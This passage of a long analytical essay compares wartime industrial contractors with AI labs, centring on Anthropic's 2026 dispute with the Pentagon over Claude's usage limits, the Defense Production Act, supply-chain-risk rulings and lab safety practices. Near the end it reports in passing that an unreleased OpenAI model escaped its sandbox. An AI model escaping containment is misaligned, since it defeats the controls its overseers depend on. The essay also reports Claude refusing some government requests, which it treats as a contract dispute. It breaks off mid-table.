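Four countries are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, because the countries also differed in their politics, their access to raw materials and how the war was going for them. Short Brothers and Junkers are also unusual cases, which historians remember because most aircraft makers kept their owners. Still, the comparison shows that strong courts were not necessary, since companies in Britain and Japan kept their property without a ruling like *Youngstown*. It also shows that legal property rights were not enough, since they did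 not protect the largest German companies when a project mattered enough to the regime.

Most of these disputes concerned who would own a factory, who would run it, and who would pay if it lost money. Junkers came closest to defending a condition that couldn't be met with money, because he wanted to decide what happened to his own designs. None of these companies won a limit on how the state could use its products, and it isn't clear that any asked for one.

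## What can US law make an AI lab do?

Göring could threaten to prosecute steelmakers who obstructed him, but an American official usually needs a statute to override a supplier's condition. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its two limits on the military's use of Claude, which were bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. If Anthropic refused, he would exclude it as a supply-chain risk or might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He chose exclusion, and two courts have since disagreed about whether that was lawful. Nobody has tested the DPA threat in court.

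### Priority and compulsion under the DPA

The government had used the DPA on AI before. President Biden used Title VII, which lets the government collect information, to make labs report on their training runs and safety tests, though his order is no longer in force. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which is much more coercive. Rozenshtein distinguishes two powers within Title I.

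One is the priority order, which the Pentagon uses routinely, including for software and IT services. Rozenshtein regards it as well established.

The other covers compelled acceptance and allocation. The president can allocate materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions" as he thinks national defense requires. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, who says this is the sort of broad wording that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The government rationed aluminum and copper under this power during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But it has used the power so little since the 1950s that nobody knows how far it reaches.

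When Hegseth made his threat, Congress had extended the DPA only through September 2026. Trump used the act again in October, which suggests it did not lapse. Congress can settle how the act applies to AI whenever it renews the act.

### Getting an existing model sooner

Suppose a lab's computers can handle 1,000 requests a second, and its customers want 1,200, including 100 for the Pentagon. If the lab cuts everyone by the same percentage, the Pentagon gets about 83. If the Pentagon has a priority order, it gets all 100, and the other customers get 900 of the 1,100 they want, or 82 percent instead of 83 percent.

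A lab would have little ground for refusing a priority order. The DPA clearly allows it, and serving one customer before another doesn't make the lab express anything. The government pays for what it uses, so the lab loses no property, and the DPA gives the lab a defense if delayed customers sue. The order doesn't change the lab's conditions, because the Pentagon gets the same product on the same terms, only sooner.

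The government would have more trouble getting a model that the lab has not released. Under the Commerce Department's DPA regulations, a company may normally reject an order for "an item not supplied". A lab holding a model back until it finishes safety tests could argue that it doesn't supply that model yet. The government would then have to rely on its contested power to compel the lab to accept the order.

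### Getting the same model without the lab's limits

Rozenshtein thinks this was the demand Hegseth most likely had in mind. The government would argue that it wants exactly the same Claude, with the same capabilities, under a different contract. It could put this argument in two ways:

- **As a priority order.** The regulations let a company turn away a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment". That favors the lab, but only until the Commerce Department directs otherwise, so the executive branch can remove the obstacle itself.
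- **As an allocation.** If the president can allocate services upon whatever conditions he thinks necessary, he can arguably decide that the lab's own conditions don't apply.

Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of its product and that it offers nobody Claude without them. It has some evidence for this. Its usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always included the two limits in dispute.

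It is unclear whether the DPA covers products a company doesn't normally make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it does. Baker replies that if Congress wanted this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Congress did state it clearly in the 1916 act. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court has been skeptical of officials who find sweeping new powers in vague old statutes. It recently used the doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine may help a lab less than it helped importers, because Congress plainly meant the DPA to let presidents direct private industry.

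Charlie Bullock, another legal analyst, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slight advantage because the allocation power is so broadly worded.

The lab's constitutional arguments look weaker. A free speech claim might fail because the lab could still criticize the government, and a court could easily treat the limits as terms of sale instead of speech. The lab could also argue that the government was taking its property, namely its right to decide how others use its model. But the usual remedy for a taking is money, which can be slow to arrive, as Pewee Coal found. The loss would also be hard to value, since a license the lab has always refused to sell has no market price.

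The lab would also find it hard to resist in practice. Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude on military systems and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. An order to drop the limits would therefore require no work that its engineers could delay or refuse. In the bargaining model, this makes C, the cost of compulsion, fairly low once the lawsuits are over.

### Getting a model retrained to drop its refusals

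Removing a refusal that the lab has trained into the model is different, because someone has to retrain the model. The government's best argument for ordering the lab to do this is that retraining counts as developing critical technology, which the DPA includes in its definition of "services."

The statutory objections are stronger against a demand for retraining, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a new contract does. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's case against Apple. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in the courts' powers, whereas the DPA expressly grants power over industry. Still, he thinks judges might hesitate to make a company build something so at odds with its own product.

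Free speech also matters more here. If choosing how to train a model is like choosing what to print in a newspaper, forced retraining makes the lab express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic choices about what to show people are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this protection extends. Anthropic could support a free speech argument by pointing out that it trains Claude on a written constitution, which it says gives the model a character and values. The government could answer that a model analyzing intelligence on a classified network is more like equipment than a newspaper.

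A property claim would again mostly get the lab compensation, although the government would be taking its engineers' work as well as the use of its model. A DPA order would bind the company, but the engineers could resign. The Army's power to compel du Pont had a similar limit in 1942.

A lab that refused a valid order would risk criminal penalties. Bullock therefore expects it to comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days to get. But Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth only had to make the threat credible enough for the company to give in, whether or not he could win such a case.

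### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Anthropic did not give in, and in early March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The first, section 3252 of title 10, began as a law Congress passed in 2010 because it worried that foreign enemies could tamper with the military's computer systems. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The government has rarely used it, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

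| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the supplier loses | Work on the military's national security systems | An agency's information-technology contracts, and subcontracts on its work |
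| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute in advance | Required in advance, unless the need is urgent |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts, one for each designation. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on March 26. In Washington, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation during the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of their order.

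### Why Judge Lin set aside the first designation

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, such as malicious code, not a company that openly states its terms. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't, because it has no access to a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But the military tests each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other AI models.

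That left only the government's distrust of the company. Judge Lin wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

In her free-speech ruling, the judge applied the usual test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Anthropic's public argument about the limits of military AI was clearly protected, and the government did not dispute that its measures could discourage speech. On the government's motive, the judge relied largely on officials' words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and the memo justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

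The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Judge Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic's two limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and praised its work. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

She also found that the Pentagon had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond first. At a hearing, the company could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it had remote access to Claude. She cited an August ruling by the D.C. Circuit itself, which had found that officials should have heard from a company before labeling it a Chinese military company.

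The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law required. It sent Congress no account of the milder measures it had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the intelligence under secretary, but it came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Two days later, he told Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal. Judge Lin thought that this statement and Hegseth's suggestion that Claude was important enough to compel under the DPA were both inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

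She struck down two broader measures along with the designation. Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth had said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government admitted that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban. But Anthropic lost its argument, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

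Her ruling did not protect Anthropic's two limits. She noted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier and left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, still thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case. The uncertainty is real, but the Pentagon could avoid it by changing suppliers, without calling Anthropic an adversary.

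### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the second

Four weeks later, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the section 4713 designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The government's case was easier under this law, which covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas focused on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude before delivering it, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, because it could not be sure the model would perform as needed.

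This reasoning doesn't require Anthropic to intend any harm. The definition covers manipulating a product's design so as to manipulate how it works. If "manipulate" needs no bad motive, a lab that trains a model to refuse certain requests can meet both parts. The lab also makes these choices again with every new version, since Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. Under this reading, it matters much less that Anthropic can't reach a model already on a military network, a fact that was very important to Judge Lin.

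There is a good argument for a narrower reading. The definition lists sabotage and malicious functions before "otherwise manipulate", so Congress may have meant that phrase to cover only other hostile acts of the same kind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind support a different reading. The broad reading also has no obvious limit, since every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, similarly warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

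The two courts also drew different conclusions from what seem to be the same incidents. In Judge Lin's account, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking with another vendor, questioned a use of Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These facts are weak evidence of planned sabotage but better evidence that Claude might not do what the military wants.

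Katsas rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Section 4713 lets an agency act before giving notice in urgent national security cases.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case by Krumins (2026), describes her dissent as depending on the definition of a supply-chain risk, which she presumably thought Anthropic did not meet. At the hearing in May, she had strongly criticized Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao had stressed how unpredictable AI is. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk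 Label*.

### How both rulings can stand

The rulings concern different orders under different laws. Judge Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation because Congress gave those cases only to the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit, in turn, was not reviewing the section 3252 designation. A company could also meet one law's definition and not the other's. If Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse a task, Anthropic may be a "person" who "manipulates" a product without being an "adversary" who "subverts" one.

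The courts' views on motive are harder to reconcile. Judge Lin found that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas found that they were responding to its position on the contract. Officials can have both motives. The ban on all business with military contractors is hard to explain except as punishment, whereas officials could have excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's own systems because it refused a contract term. But Judge Lin thought even the narrower designation was retaliatory, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to accept her finding.

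In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. A contractor may still use Claude in work for other customers, and the president's order no longer stops civilian agencies from using it.

Neither ruling is likely to be final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Judge Lin's decision. Its earlier appeal of her temporary order was already waiting at the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, while the D.C. Circuit decided its own case.

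On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no bad motive, that he had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings.

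### Is it easier to compel a lab or to exclude it?

For now, the government can exclude a lab more easily than it can compel one. An appeals court has upheld an exclusion, and if its ruling stands, an agency needs only a written finding, some evidence that the model might not do what the agency wants, and, to act at once, a claim of urgency. The Pentagon can also stop buying from a lab, which both courts accept. To compel a lab, the government would have to defend a use of the DPA that no court has considered, against a company with strong reasons to sue.

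But exclusion doesn't give the government the model. It suits a government that has another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had one. If one lab's model were far better than the rest, officials would have more reason to try the DPA, and their strongest legal case would be for demanding the same model without the contractual limits.

The form of a lab's condition also affects its legal risks. The government can more easily compel a lab to drop a limit written only into the contract than a refusal trained into the model, because removing the refusal would require the lab to build something new. But such a refusal is also the kind of restriction that the D.C. Circuit accepted as grounds for exclusion.

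## What happened when Anthropic kept two conditions in 2026?

When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with exclusion or the DPA, the Pentagon had been using Claude under the company's limits for about two years. Unlike du Pont, which in 1942 was deciding whether to start work at all, Anthropic had to decide whether to give up terms its customer had already accepted.

### The limits Anthropic loosened and the two it kept

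American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, Anthropic also supplied the Pentagon, through partner companies, with Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The parties don't dispute these facts or most of the later chronology, according to the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

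Anthropic had already loosened its rules for this work. Its policy for the Pentagon's partners allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence, and some intelligence collection. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the D.C. Circuit, adds that the company trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that the ordinary model might refuse. Anthropic kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

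Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave a different reason for each condition. He thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. He argued that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The first reason is mostly technical and could disappear as models improve, but the second becomes stronger because better models make surveillance cheaper.

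### The Pentagon demands "any lawful use"

The dispute began with GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to AI models. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could be on the portal only if the company removed every usage restriction and allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two conditions.

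On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this demand a general rule by ordering the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. In the memo giving the order, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The order made Anthropic's limits harder for officials to accept. Before then, they could have treated the limits as one supplier's terms, but now they would have to make an exception to the Secretary's published policy.

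Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. Their tone was respectful, but they seem to have understood one proposal very differently. Michael later testified in writing that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He described this as an approval role in military operations, which Anthropic denies ever seeking. The company may well have meant the exceptions as a concession, but if only the supplier can grant them, an officer who needs one during an operation has to call the company first.

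By February, both sides were arguing in public. Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the misuse of AI by democracies. An unnamed senior official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the two limits had large gray areas and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable. The next day, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cited a source who said that senior defense officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed a public fight. That claim comes from only one anonymous source, but it is consistent with how officials acted at the end of the month.

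### From the ultimatum to the removal order

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei in Washington. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses".

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He also wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

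About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic replied that no American company had ever publicly received such a designation, according to The Nightly's *Pentagon declares Anthropic a threat to national security*.

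Civilian agencies obeyed quickly, even those whose work had nothing to do with weapons. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

Hegseth's formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove the company's products from all their systems within 180 days, or by September 1.

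Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat. But he announced that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Together, these statements came close to an order to keep supplying a customer that was excluding it. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so the government never tested whether it could enforce such an order.

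### What the other labs signed

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement. It said it too had ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If so, Hegseth had apparently accepted conditions from OpenAI that he had just punished Anthropic for requesting.

The terms in the extracts that OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its model for all lawful purposes. They barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. If Pentagon policy let a drone choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and no other rule required human control, Anthropic's term would keep Claude out of that drone, but OpenAI's would not exclude its model.

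OpenAI's first wording on surveillance also relied mainly on existing law. After widespread criticism, it announced an additional sentence that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The new wording is much closer to Anthropic's limit, but it may still allow a program aimed at foreigners that also collects many Americans' communications, as Project SHAMROCK's telegram searches did.

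Amodei was scathing about the agreement. In an internal memo that leaked to a news site, he called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken over his customer, so his opinion needs some discounting, but the dispute about whether OpenAI's limits bind the government is real. OpenAI made two main arguments that they do:

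- **Fixed rules.** The contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed it, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits later by rewriting its own policy. This is useful protection against future changes, but it doesn't prohibit anything that was already lawful.
- **Technical control.** OpenAI runs the model in the cloud and keeps control of its safeguards, so it could block a forbidden use itself. But it would have to do so against a customer that had just blacklisted another lab.

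Anthropic's limits had the opposite weakness. They prohibited more, but only on paper.

Less is public about the other labs' terms. Hegseth's memo covered every contract for AI services, so Google and xAI presumably accepted some version of "any lawful use". Google has stated its own view on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its contract may not include that view. The Pentagon also uses Nemotron, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia. Anyone can download the model's weights, so Nvidia has hardly any practical control over how people use it.

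### How long it took to replace Claude

Other vendors were willing to replace Anthropic in February but weren't ready. Claude had been the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Michael later admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model".

The military kept using Claude after calling it a security risk, including in a war. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems.

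The unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, was also slow to add models. Google's Gemini had been available there since December 2025, but ChatGPT and Grok were added only on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's tools, and that Maven, the military's main system for analyzing intelligence, had switched "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A BBC story carried by Prensa Libre reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

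The replacement had taken about seven months from Hegseth's order, a month longer than he had allowed. Packard needed eleven months from signing its contract to dedicating its production line for Merlin engines. Replacing an AI model was faster, but still harder than switching to another website.

Pentagon officials and contractors describe the switch from Claude as painless. Michael said the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found Grok faster than either. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which runs Maven, said there had been no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Neither man is neutral, since Michael had helped bring about the break and Sankar said that being able to switch models was driving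 Palantir's commercial growth. Maven's users may also have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an older Claude.

An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the portal, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether Claude itself is better.

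The government also made an exception for a model it wanted. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. The National Security Agency began deploying it around the same time, according to news reports cited by the district court. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest had orders to remove Anthropic's models. Anthropic committed resources to this work without charging its national security customers. Officials appear to have enforced the exclusion less strictly where they had no good substitute.

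### What refusing cost Anthropic

The Pentagon canceled its agreement with Anthropic, which was worth up to $200 million, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the designation and the contractor ban, if they stood in full, would reduce its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be twenty times the yearly value of the canceled agreement.

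Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a court for help, and the court issued a temporary order within a month. But some of the damage was immediate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic expressing fear or confusion about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though that work had no connection with the military.

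Defense companies were the fastest to drop Claude. An investor quoted in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* said that his firm's companies were replacing Claude because most of them had large defense contracts and read the requirements strictly. Reuters reported that Lockheed Martin was among the contractors expected to remove it. No statute authorized Hegseth's wider ban, but a contractor that waited for a judge to confirm this would have risked its own contracts. Even a threat that turns out to be unlawful can therefore raise L, the supplier's loss from refusing.

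Anthropic kept its two limits, although a similar threat to a lab's other customers made the lab in the first section's bargaining example give up its condition. Anthropic may have valued the limits at more than several billion dollars, or it may have expected the courts to reduce the loss. Its executives said that dropping the limits would contradict their purpose in founding the company, which suggests that they weren't weighing this contract alone.

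### Who supported Anthropic

By late April, Anthropic had dozens of supporters in the D.C. Circuit, while nobody had yet filed a brief for the Pentagon. Besides the OpenAI and Google employees, the supporters included five technology trade associations, former secretaries of the armed services, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. They did not include OpenAI, Google or xAI themselves.

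Many of these supporters had reasons that didn't depend on Anthropic's two limits. The trade associations told the district court about "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and worried that the government could do the same to any of their members without warning. A company can object to this treatment and still be willing to sell a model for any lawful use. The support probably helped Anthropic present the designation as a threat to the whole industry, but it didn't persuade the Pentagon's other suppliers to demand the same terms.

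### Who should set the limits?

Trump and Hegseth argued that the commander in chief and the American people should decide how the military fights, not "unelected tech executives". The question of who decides comes up in the gray areas that the anonymous official complained about. Suppose a person approves a drone strike, and the drone then loses its radio link, finds the target and finishes the attack alone. It's not obvious whether that is lethal autonomous warfare. Or suppose an agency searches the travel records of 50,000 people, most of them American, for one suspect. Somebody has to decide whether that counts as mass surveillance, and a supplier that wrote the ban has a strong claim to say what it means.

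Thayer, the think-tank analyst who supported the Pentagon in court, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that continues to do business with the government but keeps some control.

Anthropic agrees with more of this than its critics suggest. It told the court that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. Amodei said he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation. Anthropic saw itself as only declining to sell its product for two purposes, for which the Pentagon could buy another product. This is a persuasive answer to the charge that Anthropic had a veto, since the company couldn't see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off.

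The Pentagon's best reply is that it couldn't simply switch to another supplier in February, because it had no other model ready and was about to rely on Claude in a war. But the Pentagon had created this dependence itself, as Michael admitted, and the argument is much weaker now that it has several suppliers.

The surveillance limit raises a harder question, because it covered things that the government may legally do. The Pentagon can already collect large amounts of information on Americans, from social media posts to permits for carrying concealed weapons. To use invented figures, suppose an analyst needs two hours to combine such records into a profile of one person. Profiling a million people would take two million hours, or a year's work for a thousand analysts. If a model can do it for ten cents a profile, the job would cost $100,000. Congress had less need to forbid such a project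 when it was too expensive to attempt.

Officials can argue that if the law is out of date, Congress should change it, and that a company's terms of service are a poor substitute because nobody votes on them and the company can drop them whenever it likes, as Google did with its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Anthropic can reply that its terms cover only its own product and leave Congress free to act, and that somebody has to decide what the models do in the meantime. That seems right, but one company's refusal doesn't fill the gap in the law if its competitors will accept the work.

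Anthropic's case on autonomous weapons rests more on expertise than its case on surveillance does. Anthropic knows more than a general does about how Claude fails, much as du Pont's engineers knew more than the Army about chemical plants. But the Pentagon tests every model before using it and might reasonably reach its own conclusion about reliability. The two sides could settle part of that disagreement with better evidence, but testing Claude's reliability wouldn't settle how much surveillance Americans should accept.

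### Did Anthropic keep its conditions?

Anthropic met the first requirement for keeping a condition, which is to put it in writing. Both limits were in the usage policy that the Pentagon's partners accepted, and Anthropic did not remove them under pressure.

The second test, whether the buyer obeys the condition in practice, is impossible to apply. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. After its leaders had publicly rejected the limits, the military used Claude for seven months, in Iran and elsewhere. No public evidence shows that the military broke the limits, but Anthropic would have had no reliable way to find out.

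The third test is whether the condition outlasts the emergency. Anthropic kept the limits in its terms, but they lost most of their effect on the Pentagon because the military stopped using Claude and the limits never applied to its other suppliers. An officer who wants a model for one of the two uses that Anthropic ruled out can now turn to another lab, and in most cases will probably need to ask only whether the use is lawful.

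## How closely does a frontier AI lab resemble a wartime contractor?

Anthropic's two limits concern how a buyer uses a finished model. Most of labs' current safety conditions apply earlier, while the lab is training, testing and guarding the model. In that respect, the labs resemble du Pont's engineers at Hanford more than Henry Ford.

### The labs' safety conditions in 2026

The best-known limits on use are the two bans in Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's approach to testing before release. Researchers develop a new model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. When OpenAI's staff start using the model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. The company adds protections against misuse for outside customers.

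Anthropic recently tightened its security rules and delayed a training run at the same time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

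OpenAI slowed its own training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's next model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills.

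Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs with much the same access as employees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company would accept such evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He seems to have been slightly too pessimistic, since Anthropic announced its six-week delay a month later.

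| Condition | Type | Nearest historical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | End-use restriction | Ford's refusal to build engines for Britain |
| Testing before release | Safety in production | The trial and pilot plants du Pont normally built first |
| Security rules | Safety in production | Isolation and secrecy at Hanford, which the Army also wanted |
| Delays in training or release | Safety in production | None; manufacturers in 1917 and 1940 delayed to get better terms |
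| Outside review | Safety in production, loosely | None; only the project's own partners reviewed Hanford's design |

Strictly speaking, some of these are not yet conditions, because a lab that delays its own training run has not refused anyone. Anthropic's position would be tested if the Pentagon asked for the new model in November and the company insisted on January. OpenAI's position is also untested. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that labs should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error. But it called full safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk like those used in aviation, an "aspirational north star".

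None of these conditions covers liability, which was du Pont's main concern in 1942. The labs may come to want indemnity like du Pont's. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Groves gave a similar reason for indemnifying du Pont.

### Six differences that change the bargain

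A lab's situation differs from a wartime manufacturer's in six ways that affect the bargaining model. As before, A is the state's loss from accepting a condition, R is its loss from replacing the supplier, C is its loss from compelling the supplier, and L is the supplier's loss from refusing.

| Circumstance | Effect in the model | Effect on the lab's position |
|---|---|---|
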